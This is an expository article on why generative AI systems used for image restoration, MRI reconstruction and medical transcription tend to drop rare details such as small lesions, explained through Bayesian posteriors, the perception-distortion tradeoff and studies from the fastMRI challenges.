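# Regression toward typical content: how generative AI systems lose rare details

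## How a model fills in what its input leaves out

Generative AI models learn from large collections of text, images or recordings and produce new material of the same kind. People use them to invent things, but also for tasks that have a right answer, such as sharpening a blurred photograph, building a medical image from a shortened scan, transcribing speech or writing up a meeting. The input to these tasks rarely determines the whole output, and the model fills in the rest with what was common in its training data. This can happen with AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the clinical notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran consultations through three commercial scribes. In one telephone call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, and one scribe produced a note that included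 a physical examination.

Clinical notes ordinarily include an examination, but that call was unusual because there wasn't one. The note records an examination anyway, and it reads well. This raises the questions of when a model trained to produce realistic output will remove rare and important details, and whether anyone could have recovered them.

### Prior and posterior

Researchers have worked this out most fully for images, where they can specify both the original and how it was degraded. When a camera blurs an image or a scanner records only part of the signal, different originals can produce the same input. Friedman and Weiss (2021) note in *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* that infinitely many clean images often fit a single degraded one.

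To choose among them a model needs some expectation of what originals look like. Its prior is the probability it gives to each possible original before the input comes in, learned from how common things were in its training data. Its posterior is the probability of each possible original once the input has come in. Bayes' rule connects the two, and Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, write it for imaging as

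p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / Z(y)

where x is a possible original, y is the input, p(x) is the prior and p(x | y) the posterior. The term p(y | x), the likelihood, is how probable that input would be if x were the truth. Z(y) only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. A rare original starts with a small p(x), and it takes a large likelihood to make up for that.

Few systems in use perform this calculation explicitly. A network trained on pairs of inputs and outputs learns a prior from its examples, and the formula describes what an ideal version of that network would compute.

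### Three ways to get one output

A posterior is a whole range of possibilities, while a radiologist wants one picture and a reader one text. There are three standard ways to get from one to the other:

- The **posterior mean** is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their posterior probability. It has the smallest expected squared error, so a network trained to minimize squared error approximates it.
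- The **most probable answer** (MAP, for maximum a posteriori) is the single original with the highest posterior probability.
- **Posterior sampling** draws one possible original at random, each with its posterior probability. A second run may give a different result.

Friedman and Weiss show the difference between averaging and sampling with pictures of coloured shoes. They turned one picture grey, added noise and tried to restore it. The average of all the colours the shoe might have had is grey, so the posterior mean was a grey shoe, while samples came out in several believable colours. The most probable answer was also the grey shoe, because the probabilities in their example follow a bell curve. Averaging samples has the same effect. In *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling* (2026), averaging several samples improved pixel accuracy but merged their varied colours into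 one intermediate colour.

### A lesion in a thousand scans

Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a small lesion at a certain spot. A quick, incomplete scan shows a faint pattern there in half of the patients with the lesion and in one in twenty of those without it, so the pattern is ten times as likely with a lesion as without one. Among 10,000 patients, the pattern would appear in 50 of the 100 with a lesion and 495 of the 9,900 without one. The probability that a patient with the pattern has a lesion is therefore 50/545, or about 9.2%. This is about nine times the original 1%, but a lesion is still unlikely.

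Among 1,000 patients whose scans show this pattern, about 92 have the lesion. Here, 1 stands for the contrast of a lesion and 0 for healthy tissue.

The posterior mean shows a faint smear at 9% contrast in all 1,000 scans, whether or not the patient has a lesion. The most probable answer shows healthy tissue in every scan and misses all 92 lesions. Posterior sampling draws a lesion in about 92 scans, the correct number. But every scan contains the same evidence, so sampling is as likely to draw a lesion for a healthy patient as for a sick one, and only about 8 of the 92 (9.2%) are in patients who have one. Sampling therefore misses about 83 real lesions and adds about 83 false ones.

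| Output rule | Lesions shown | Of these, real | Real lesions missed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | a 9% smear in all 1,000 | – | none shown clearly | 0.083 |
| Most probable answer | 0 | 0 | 92 | 0.092 |
| Posterior sampling | 92 | 8 | 83 | 0.167 |

If p is the posterior probability, 10/109, the errors in the last column are p(1 − p), p and 2p(1 − p). Sampling has exactly twice the error of the mean, a ratio that Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved for posterior sampling in general in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. The most probable answer comes close to the best possible squared error and is correct for about 908 patients in 1,000, compared with about 833 for sampling. It achieves this by never reporting a lesion, yet anyone choosing between the two on average accuracy would prefer it.

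Sampling keeps the overall rate of rare features right but doesn't put them in the right cases. That might be good enough for a study of how common lesions are, but not for diagnosing a patient, at least with a single sample. A radiologist who saw a hundred samples from one scan would find a lesion in about nine of them and would know that the scan hadn't settled whether the patient had one. A single sample hides this uncertainty because it looks equally certain whether or not it shows a lesion.

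If 1 in 100 patients has a lesion, the most probable answer shows one only when the scan is more than 99 times as likely with a lesion as without. For a feature that half of all patients have, the scan only has to be more likely with the feature than without it. Choosing the most probable answer therefore drops rare features on evidence that would be enough to include common ones.

A feature can vanish without being very rare. In an example by Blau and Michaeli, the original is −1, 0 or 1, with −1 and 1 equally common, and the input is that number plus random noise. By their formula, if 0 makes up less than about 23% of the originals, it is never the most probable answer, whatever the input.

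The most probable answer can even belong to an uncommon category. Blau and Michaeli also mixed 54,000 images of handwritten digits with 5,400 blank ones, added noise and restored them. As the noise grew, the most probable answer was more often a blank image, although ten of every eleven originals show a digit. The blank images are all alike, so their share of the probability falls on a single image, while the digits' share is spread over 54,000 different drawings. A lesion that can take many shapes is at the same disadvantage, because its probability is spread over those shapes, while the absence of a lesion is a single alternative.

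### Erasure, substitution and hallucination

Erasure means that the output omits a real detail of the source. Hallucination means that the output adds plausible content that is not in the source. In a substitution, the output replaces a rare detail of the source with a common one. In the scan example, choosing the most probable answer only erases lesions, while sampling erases them in some patients and hallucinates them in others.

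The smear left by the posterior mean is harder to classify, because definitions of hallucination differ. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) limits the term to content that looks meaningful but that the measurement does not support, and treats blurring and missing texture separately. By that definition, a 9% smear is mostly a loss of quality, and fairly unlikely to mislead, since a blurred picture at least looks blurred. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which a false detail can be something added, removed or replaced, so a scan that wrongly shows healthy tissue where there is a lesion also counts as a hallucination.

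A single filled-in word can be an erasure, a hallucination and a substitution at once. In one of the notes that Fox and colleagues checked, Cetraben, a moisturizer prescribed for the skin, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. The moisturizer is missing (erasure), and a drug that nobody prescribed appears (hallucination) in the moisturizer's place (substitution). Cetirizine is presumably the more common word in medical text. It is also plausible in a medication list, so a reader without the recording has little reason to question it.

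### Regression toward the mean

Regression toward the mean, an older phrase that sounds like a name for this process, describes a relationship between two imperfectly correlated quantities. The phrase comes from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) set out his data on the heights of parents and their children. According to his book *Natural Inheritance*, sons deviate from the average height in the same direction as the parent, but on average by only one-third as much. The sons of a man six inches above average would be, on average, two inches above it. No one's height has been changed or lost, and individual sons may still be taller than their fathers.

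Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, applied the phrase "regression toward the mean" to AI output that varies less than the world does. They had ChatGPT predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. When it had only age, race and gender, its predictions varied much less than the real incomes. Adding people's occupations and past earnings restored some of the variation. When ChatGPT rewrote 2,000 scientific abstracts from the subject or title alone, the results also resembled one another more than the originals did.

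Rare details can be lost when a model's outputs vary less than the real data. The posterior mean is the clearest case, showing a lesion of contrast 1 at 0.09. But details can also be lost when variation is preserved. In the scan example, posterior sampling produces all the variation of the real patients and the right number of lesions, yet about 83 of the 92 real lesions are missing. Regression toward typical content here means that an individual output has something ordinary where its source had something unusual, whether or not the outputs as a group are too similar.

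### Lost or overridden

Whether anyone can recover a detail depends on where it was lost, and sometimes the input never contained it. In another consultation from the scribe study, the patient's answer to the question about allergies is inaudible, but the note records a definite allergy to aspirin. No scribe could have recovered the answer, but the system could have left the field blank.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, call the amount lost in this way the inherent uncertainty of a problem, a limit that holds for any method. Iagaru and colleagues express this limit geometrically. If two realistic originals could both have produced the input, any output must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. Lowering this limit requires a better measurement rather than a better model.

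In the telephone call, the clinician said that no examination was possible, and the note contradicted this. The inaudible answer differs because the recording didn't capture the information. For images, a mechanical test can separate these two situations by applying the same blurring or sampling that damaged the original to the output, then comparing the result with the actual input. *HalluGen* (2025) calls an error intrinsic if it fails this comparison and extrinsic if it passes. An extrinsic error agrees with everything the scanner measured, so only the true original or outside knowledge can expose it. A person with the recording can check the telephone note in much the same way, but nobody can check the inaudible answer like this.

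Whether a model can use a detail in its input can depend on how much noise it was trained to handle. Iagaru and colleagues trained three copies of one network to sharpen small, blurred images of handwritten digits, and kept every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The copy trained without noise restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits missing from its training set. The copy trained with the most noise turned a 4 into a 9. That noise measured 0.6, while the closest pairs of blurred images in the collection differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 on the same scale, so a network trained for such noise has to treat differences of that size as meaningless. This copy therefore ignored details that the noise-free copy could use, and fell back on the digits in its training set.

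The lesion is also a mixed case. The information needed to tell which 92 of the 1,000 patients had one was lost, and no method could recover it. But the tenfold evidence was in every scan, and it is missing entirely from the most probable answer.

Real systems can also weigh the input incorrectly against the prior. Burns and Fridovich-Keil studied samplers built on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. They found that a widely used method can give the input too much or too little weight during these steps, and so produce typical images that contradict the measurement. A sampler that ignored the scans would draw lesions in only 10 of the 1,000 patients, and about one of those would be real. A sampler that weighed the scans correctly, but had learned from data in which the lesion was ten times too rare, would also draw about 10. Nobody could tell from the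 pictures alone whether to change the sampler, as the first fault requires, or the training data, as the second does.

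## The trade-off between accuracy and realism

Researchers score image restoration methods separately for accuracy and realism, because a restored image can be close to its original and still look fake, or look real but show something that was never there. Blau and Michaeli proved that the two scores conflict whenever the input does not fully determine the original. Past a certain point, a method can reduce its average error only by making its outputs less realistic as a group. The theory also implies that a method can drop a rare feature completely with hardly any effect on its realism score.

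### Two scores

Distortion is the expected error E[Δ(x, x̂)], where x is the original, x̂ is the output and Δ is any measure of the difference between two images, most commonly squared error. The average weights each pair of original and input by how often it occurs.

Perceptual quality is measured by the distance d(p_X, p_X̂) between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the method's outputs, which is zero when the two are identical. This measure doesn't compare each output with its own original, so a method that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality but very large distortion.

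One such distance has a direct meaning. Suppose a judge sees a single image, which is equally likely to be real or restored, and has to decide which it is. The total-variation distance, d_TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images. The best possible judge is right with probability

1/2 + d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)/2

which is a coin toss when the distributions match and a certainty when they have no images in common.

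The thousand scans in the earlier example all contained the same evidence. Varying the evidence helps show how the two scores treat a rare feature. In a new example, there are 1,000 blurred photographs of parked cars, and 100 of the cars have a roof rack. A faint line appears above the roof in 200 of the photographs, and 80 of those cars have a rack. The other 20 racks are among the 800 photographs without a line. The posterior probability of a rack is therefore 40% where there is a line and 2.5% where there isn't.

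The most probable answer is "no rack" for every car. If the method is otherwise perfect, its outputs differ from real photographs only by lacking the racks that appear in 10% of them, so d_TV is 0.1 and the best judge is right 55% of the time. The posterior mean shows a faint rack on every car, at 40% or 2.5% of full contrast. No real car looks like that, so the best judge is always right.

### Why a better measure of error doesn't help

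Blau and Michaeli showed both failures using a mix of digits and blank images. The posterior mean blurred the digits into grey shapes that matched nothing in the collection, while the most probable answer was sharp but too often blank.

Blau and Michaeli proved that a better measure of error can't, in general, prevent these results. For any given input, the output with the smallest expected error depends only on the posterior for that input, not on how often the input occurs. Suppose that some inputs become more common while their posteriors stay the same. The mix of originals shifts, and the mix of outputs has to shift in exactly the same way if the two are still to match. They can match after every such change only if the outputs for each input follow its posterior distribution, which means posterior sampling.

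A method can minimize an error without choosing at random, because if several outputs are equally good for an input, always returning the same one does just as well. So posterior sampling can't be the only method that minimizes the error. If an error measure has a single best method, that method can produce realistic outputs in one setting, but after some arbitrarily small change to the setting, the best method's outputs won't be realistic. If several methods tie for the smallest error, at least one of them produces unrealistic outputs.

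The trade-off itself is a function, the best perceptual quality that any method can reach with a distortion of at most D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(x, x̂)] ≤ D

Allowing more error never rules out a method, so P(D) never rises as D grows. For the usual distances it is also convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. This is because choosing between two methods by coin toss gives the average of their errors, and a distance from real images that is at most the average of theirs. Near the minimum error, a small further gain in accuracy therefore means a large loss of realism.

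Blau and Michaeli found the same pattern in 16 programs that enlarge small photographs fourfold. They used six measures of error, and on each one, no program combined low error with high realism. The conflict tended to be milder with measures that capture the meaning of an image. They measured realism by how closely an image's statistics match those of natural photographs. Because they scored each image separately, this measure could not have shown that a program never produced a certain kind of content.

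### Twice the minimum error

Posterior sampling is perfectly realistic, since drawing each output from its posterior reproduces the distribution of the originals. As with the scans, its squared error is exactly twice the minimum. To see why, fix an input and let m be the posterior mean and v the posterior variance, that is, the average squared distance of the possible originals from m. The posterior mean has an expected squared error of v. The sampler returns x̂, a second draw from the same posterior, and its error is

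x − x̂ = (x − m) − (x̂ − m)

Each bracket has an average square of v. The two draws are independent given the input, so the product of the brackets averages to zero and the expected squared error is v + v = 2v. This is true for every input, so it is also true for the average over all inputs.

For the cars, the minimum squared error is 200 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 800 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 67.5 per 1,000 photographs, counting a fully wrong answer as 1. Posterior sampling doubles this to 135, a loss of 3 decibels. The most realistic of the 16 enlargement programs had close to this loss compared with the most accurate ones.

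### Realism for less than double

A factor of two is enough for perfect realism, but it is often more than necessary. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, turned the question around and asked for the smallest squared error D(P) at a given distance P from real images. They measured the distance by moving images. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared change that turns one collection of images into another. With this choice the answer is always

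D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

where D* is the error of the posterior mean and P* is the distance between its outputs and real images. Perfect realism, P = 0, therefore costs D* + P*². One way to turn posterior means into real images is to replace each with its own original, which costs D* on average. The cheapest way can't cost more, so P*² is at most D*, and the total is at most 2D*.

Outputs can match the distribution of the originals with far less added error than posterior sampling produces. Suppose the original is a single number from a bell curve with variance 1, and the input adds noise, also with variance 1. The posterior mean is half the input. Its mean squared error is 0.5, but its outputs have a variance of only 0.5. Multiplying them by √2 brings the variance back to 1, so they have the same distribution as the originals. The error rises only to 2 − √2, or about 0.59, while posterior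 sampling would have an error of 1. According to Freirich and colleagues, no other method that matches the distribution has a lower error than posterior sampling when the input determines some features exactly and gives no information about the rest. They consider this unlikely in most practical cases.

They construct the most accurate realistic method by computing the posterior means and then changing them as little as possible to match the distribution of real images. In the car example, 100 photographs have to end up with a rack. The smallest change is to put all 100 racks where the posterior mean is already highest, on half of the 200 cars with a line.

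| Method | Racks shown | Of these, real | Real racks missed | Squared error | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | faint, on all 1,000 | – | none shown clearly | 67.5 | 100% |
| Most probable answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 55% |
| Posterior sampling | 100 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 135 | 50% |
| Most accurate realistic method | 100 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 50% |

The rearrangement restores more real racks than sampling does and invents fewer, but it misrepresents how likely a rack is. Someone who ran it many times on one photograph would see a rack half the time where the true probability is 40%, and never where it is 2.5%. It always loses the 20 racks that left no line, and repeated runs would not show that those racks were possible, whereas repeated sampling would.

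Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) built a practical version, *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*. One network learns to predict the posterior mean. They add a little noise to this prediction, and a second network learns the direction from the noisy prediction to the true image, then moves the prediction that way in small steps. They proved that, without the added noise and under mild mathematical conditions, the result is perfectly realistic and its squared error is no larger than that of posterior sampling.

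They compared it with ten other methods for restoring degraded photographs of faces. It had the smallest squared error and the best FID, a widely used realism score that compares the averages and spreads of neural network features from two collections of images. The method with the next best FID was about 1.6 decibels less accurate. Both scores are calculated over whole collections of faces, though, so a method can improve both while restoring unusual faces poorly.

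### Realism and consistency with the input

Researchers call an output consistent if degrading it again gives back the input. In *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022) proved that posterior sampling is the only method that is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent, if the degradation involves no randomness. Shrinking an image or removing its colour meets this condition, but adding noise doesn't.

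Real images can be grouped by the degraded image each would produce. Given a degraded image, a consistent method always outputs an image from the corresponding group. If its outputs also have the same distribution as real images overall, they must have the same distribution within each group. The method therefore draws images from each group in their true proportions, which is posterior sampling.

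So, for degradations of this kind, a realistic method that beats sampling on squared error must sometimes return images that the input rules out. A method that always gives the same output for the same input can't be fully realistic and also avoid such images, unless the input determines the original. It can come close, but only by behaving erratically. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues demonstrated this with a random point in a disc as the original and its horizontal position as the input. Their formula gives a vertical position that swings rapidly up and down as the input changes. Its outputs covered the disc so densely that 1,000 of them scored almost perfectly on standard measures. If an image restorer worked like this, differences in the input too small to see could determine whether it showed a rare feature.

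A network trained on the same task to be less sensitive to its input lost recall, the share of real examples that a method can produce. Precision, the share of outputs that could be real, can stay high even as recall falls. Someone who checks only whether each output is believable is checking precision, so they can miss erasure, which is a failure of recall.

JPEG compression is an everyday example, because it discards detail by rounding numbers in a fixed way. In *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling*, Man, Ohayon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to restore compressed images, penalizing outputs that were unrealistic or inconsistent with the compressed image. In theory, only posterior sampling achieves both full realism and full consistency. In practice, the networks improved on both up to a point, after which improving one worsened the other.

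They also proved that the posterior mean is always consistent with a JPEG file. Rounding confines each number to an interval, and the average of numbers in an interval stays in it. A blurred average can therefore pass the consistency test even though it has lost every rare detail that the compression left uncertain.

### Perfect realism and uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues found another factor of two, for the unpredictability of the error rather than its size. They measured unpredictability by entropy power, which for a single number is the variance of an equally unpredictable bell curve. A problem's inherent uncertainty is the entropy power of the original once the input is known. They proved that the error of a perfectly realistic method has at least twice this entropy power, and exactly twice if all the distributions are bell curves.

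Their definition of realism is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's because the outputs must match the possible originals for each input separately, not only across all inputs together. In the car example, racks must appear on 40% of the photographs with a line and 2.5% of the others, which rules out the rearrangement with lower error. Perfect realism in this sense is posterior sampling. The error is then the difference between two independent draws from the same posterior, and the entropy power of that difference is at least the sum of the entropy powers of the two draws.

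Cohen and colleagues present this as a warning about hallucination and suggest that users may sometimes want to put safety before realism. That advice is reasonable, but low uncertainty in their sense doesn't protect rare details. If a method always returns the same output for a given input, subtracting that output from the original shifts the values without changing how unpredictable they are. Every such method therefore reaches the minimum uncertainty, even one that always returns a blank image.

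### How little a dropped class changes the score

Suppose a class of images makes up a share e of real examples, and a method never produces it but is otherwise perfect, so the other classes fill the missing share in proportion. The dropped class then has the largest gap in probability of any set of images, with probability e among real images and 0 among outputs, so d_TV = e. The best judge answers "real" on seeing the rare class and "restored" otherwise, and is right with probability 1/2 + e/2.

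For a class that makes up one in a thousand images, this is 50.05%, so a judge who knew exactly what was missing would beat a coin toss by one correct answer in 2,000. Erasing the class barely affects this score, and an ordinary fault such as a slight blur can easily affect it more.

FID can be even less sensitive. If the features of the rare class lie a distance L from those of the other images, dropping the class moves the average feature by eL, where e is the class's share of the images. FID squares this shift, so for a class that makes up one in a thousand images, the shift adds only a millionth of L² to the score. The part of the score that compares spreads also changes, but usually only slightly for a rare class.

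Generators with very different faults can also have the same total-variation distance from the real distribution. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) compares two imperfect generators of numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. One never produces anything below 0.2. The other covers the whole range but produces only 30% of its numbers in the lower half, instead of 50%. Both are at a distance of 0.2 from the real distribution, but only the first omits part of the range entirely.

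Judging several examples at once distinguishes the two generators. If all the examples in a batch come from the same source, judging two at a time raises the distance to 0.36 for the generator with the gap and only to 0.24 for the other. In general, if a generator drops a class that makes up a fraction e of the real images, the distance for batches of m images is 1 − (1 − e)^m. If that class makes up one in a thousand images, the judge needs to see about 700 images at once to be right 75% of the time.

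Lin and colleagues used this idea to train generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. Their test images combined three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations, each making up about one in a thousand images. With a small discriminator that received one image at a time, the generator produced about 79 of the combinations on average. With two images at a time it produced about 485, and with four about 667. Giving the discriminator groups of images reduced mode collapse, but a third of the combinations were still missing even with groups of four.

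A method with a perfect realism score can still fail by putting the right number of rare features in the wrong images, as sampling did with the lesions. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli, 2024) measures realism separately for different groups of originals. In the car example, posterior sampling gives a wrong answer for 67.5% of the cars with a rack and 7.5% of those without. The overall mix is right because the 67.5 missing racks and the 67.5 invented ones cancel out, but the errors affect a much larger share of the smaller group.

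If a group makes up one in a thousand cases, a method can fail on every member, have a distance of only about 0.001 for everyone else, and still have a perfect overall score. Reporting a separate score for each group would reveal the failure, but only if someone has defined the group. Ohayon and colleagues also proved that no method can be perfect for two groups at once if the degradation makes them overlap more than the originals did.

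### Errors that matter more than others

The theorems don't specify which error to measure, but squared error and the other standard measures weight a missed rack and an invented one equally. Blau and Michaeli mention medical imaging as a field where accuracy may matter more than realism. But the output that is most accurate on average can omit rare details, as it did for the scans. In the table, leaving out every rack gives a smaller error than even the most accurate realistic method.

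If a missed rack counts ten times as much as an invented one, the best rule is to show a rack whenever its probability is above 1/11, which is true of all 200 cars with a line. This restores 80 of the 100 real racks and invents 120. The outputs then contain twice as many racks as real photographs do, and the best judge is right 55% of the time, as often as when the method showed no racks at all. The trade-off applies to every measure of error, but with this one, realism is lost to keep what is rare. The theory can't determine the weight, so someone has to choose it.

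### Methods in 2026

Recent methods let users choose a point on the curve after training. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) trained a single network whose output depends on an adjustable number, the lookahead. When the network removes noise, the lowest setting returns the posterior mean, and the highest is meant to produce outputs that match real images. They proved that the settings in between follow the formula of Freirich and colleagues exactly for data that follow a bell curve with the same variance in every direction.

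For photographs, the match is only approximate. When Zilberstein and colleagues restored pictures of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, going from the lowest to the highest setting improved FID from 13.5 to 9.1 and reduced accuracy by about 1.8 decibels. For images with one large block missing, the highest settings did not follow this pattern, and on some other tasks competing methods produced more realistic images.

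Other papers from the same year reach the curve with different methods. *FIRM* (2026) adjusts the balance between accuracy and realism by changing the number of sampling steps. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) applies diffusion models to the same trade-off between squared error and Wasserstein distance. *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) criticizes methods that start from the posterior mean because they split the task into two disconnected stages.

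These methods don't all target the same kind of realism. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) points out that results for realism judged input by input don't carry over directly to realism judged over all outputs together. Flow map denoisers target the second kind, which FID also measures.

The theorems assume the distribution of real images is known, but developers have only a finite collection of examples. If a class is missing from the training images, a method can match them perfectly and never produce that class. The test images may not reveal the gap. *FIRM* reports results on 400 pictures of cats and 1,000 of celebrities, which its appendix calls larger test sets. A class that makes up one in a thousand images has a 67% chance of being absent from a random set of 400 and a 37% chance for a set of 1,000. If it is absent, neither the accuracy score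 nor the realism score can show whether the method would have erased it.

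## Small lesions in MRI scans

In 2019, New York University and Facebook held the fastMRI challenge, a competition to shorten magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the knee. Entrants received only part of the data from each scan and had to reconstruct the full image. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes two abnormalities that the leading entries lost. One was an osteophyte (a small bony growth) that appeared in the full scan but in none of the four best reconstructions from a quarter of the data. The other was a tear in the meniscus (a pad of cartilage) that none of the four best reconstructions from an eighth of the data showed clearly.

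The organizers scored entries by SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. With a quarter of the data, the four best entries each averaged 0.927 or 0.928. Seven radiologists then ranked these four by overall image quality, and three of them gave first place to the entry that came last overall.

In the next year's challenge, on brain scans, radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues report in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) that some models replaced an abnormality with a more normal structure, such as a blood vessel or a groove in the brain's surface. These images still had high SSIM scores. But in 16 of the 18 cases that the radiologists ranked, their favourite among the three finalists also had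 the highest SSIM. Several radiologists said they would accept none of the reconstructions made from an eighth of the data.

Knoll and colleagues warn against blaming machine learning for the missing osteophyte, because any method might have lost it with so little data. The models also handled one unusual knee, which contained a metal implant. Whether a better model could have shown the osteophyte depends on what the shortened scan measured.

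### What a faster scan leaves out

An MRI scanner measures how strongly an image contains each of many wave patterns, from broad to fine. The Fourier transform turns these measurements, known as k-space, into a picture. Scans are slow because the scanner collects k-space bit by bit. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) defines an acceleration factor R, where a scan with R = 4 collects a quarter of the samples. Many different images fit the collected samples, so the reconstruction method needs a prior, meaning assumptions about which images are likely.

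A row of four pixels is enough to show the problem. A full scan of the row takes four measurements. If the scanner skips every second measurement, the remaining two give only the sum of pixels 1 and 3 and the sum of pixels 2 and 4. In this example, healthy tissue has a brightness of 10.

| Pixels | Sum of 1 and 3 | Sum of 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 (healthy) | 20 | 20 |
| 12, 10, 8, 10 | 20 | 20 |
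| 12, 10, 10, 10 (bright lesion) | 22 | 20 |
| 10, 10, 12, 10 | 22 | 20 |
| 11, 10, 11, 10 | 22 | 20 |

A bright spot with a matching dark spot gives the same measurements as healthy tissue. A bright spot alone changes the measurements, but they can't show whether it is in pixel 1, in pixel 3 or spread over both.

For a full-sized scan, let A stand for the measuring process, so that an image x produces the data y = Ax. Any reconstruction x̂ then splits into two parts:

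x̂ = A⁺Ax̂ + (I − A⁺A)x̂

Here the identity matrix I leaves an image unchanged, and A⁺, the pseudoinverse, turns measurements back into the simplest image that fits them. The scanner can measure the first part. The second part is in the null space of A, so A turns it into zero. In the example, the pattern 2, 0, −2, 0 is in the null space.

The consistency check described earlier compares Ax̂ with y. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check can't detect anything a model erases or invents in the null space, which grows as scans get faster. Forcing the output to agree with the data doesn't help either because, according to *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026), this correction overwrites the measured part of the image but not the null-space part.

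Few lesions are entirely in the null space, the part of an image that the measurements miss. Iagaru and colleagues isolated the null-space part of abnormalities that radiologists had marked in fastMRI scans. Adding such a part to a scan hardly changed their network's output. One larger mass, however, left a clear trace in the measurements, so no method could add or remove it and still agree with them. Checking a reconstruction against the measurements therefore offers some protection for large lesions. A small lesion changes the measurements less, and the change can be smaller than the mismatch that the check allows for noise.

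Real scanners also have several receiving coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. A coil close to pixel 1 would help distinguish that pixel from pixel 3. The knee scans in the 2019 challenge came from 15 coils, so even with an eighth of the samples there were more equations than unknowns. But the coils pick up signals from overlapping areas, and Knoll and colleagues note that solving the problem still requires prior knowledge.

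### Absent or only weak

Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, tested whether faster scans lose small features or only weaken them. They drew shapes of ten connected pixels on knee scans and discarded most of the k-space data. They then compared the remaining data with those from the same scan without the shape, and found a difference in more than 99% of cases.

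They then tried 11 random shapes and positions on each scan and recorded the one a network reconstructed worst. They tested a U-Net, a common general-purpose image network, and I-RIM, which had won one track of the 2019 challenge. Finally, they retrained both networks on scans with added shapes, giving extra weight to errors around them. The table shows how often the worst shape disappeared.

| Network | R = 4 | R = 4, retrained | R = 8 | R = 8, retrained |
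|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 89% | 3.4% | 93% | 13% |
| I-RIM | 11% | 0.01% | 91% | 2.9% |

The measurements were the same before and after retraining, so the first networks had been overriding evidence that the measurements already contained. The added shapes were rare or absent in the original training data but common in the retraining data. Retraining hardly affected accuracy over the whole image.

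The results for real lesions were much weaker. A radiologist had marked abnormalities in cartilage, meniscus and bone. Retraining on artificial shapes changed the average error inside these areas by less than 2%, sometimes for the worse. Giving extra weight to the real lesions during training cut I-RIM's error there by about 9%, but it raised the U-Net's error by 4% at R = 4. Networks can evidently learn to keep one kind of small feature without learning to keep others.

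The 99% figure also shows only that some trace of a shape survived, which may not be enough to reconstruct it. Calivá and colleagues simulated a scanner with a single coil, so their results may not apply to hospital scanners. Nobody has established whether evidence of the osteophyte was missing or the models failed to use it.

### White-matter lesions in thick slices

Thicker slices can also shorten a scan, and they are common with FLAIR, a type of MRI scan that darkens the fluid around the brain so that damaged white matter stands out as bright spots. These spots are a sign of disease in the brain's small blood vessels, and they predict stroke, cognitive decline and dementia. If a lesion 2 mm thick lies inside a 5 mm slice, healthy tissue fills the other 3 mm, so averaging over the slice leaves the lesion with roughly 40% of its contrast.

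Super-resolution programs try to recover thin slices from thick ones. Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, studied what this does to individual lesions. They used scans of 29 older adults with a resolution of 1 mm in every direction, on which an expert had outlined 2,597 lesions. Of these, 2,016 were less than 3 mm across, 468 were 3–6 mm, 74 were 6–10 mm and 39 were larger. Khodakarami and colleagues blurred and resampled the scans to imitate slices 3 mm and 5 mm thick, then restored them with three methods:

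- **Cubic interpolation** draws smooth curves between the measured values and involves no learning.
- **An implicit neural representation** is a network that fits the image as a continuous function. This one also used a sharp scan of another type, T1-weighted, as a guide to the patient's anatomy.
- **ECLARE** learns to sharpen the slices from the thick-slice FLAIR scan alone.

They then ran MARS-WMH, a program that automatically outlines white-matter lesions, on every version. They counted a lesion as erased if the program found it in the original scan but not in the restored one. They counted a spot as a hallucination if the program marked it only after restoration and the expert had not outlined it.

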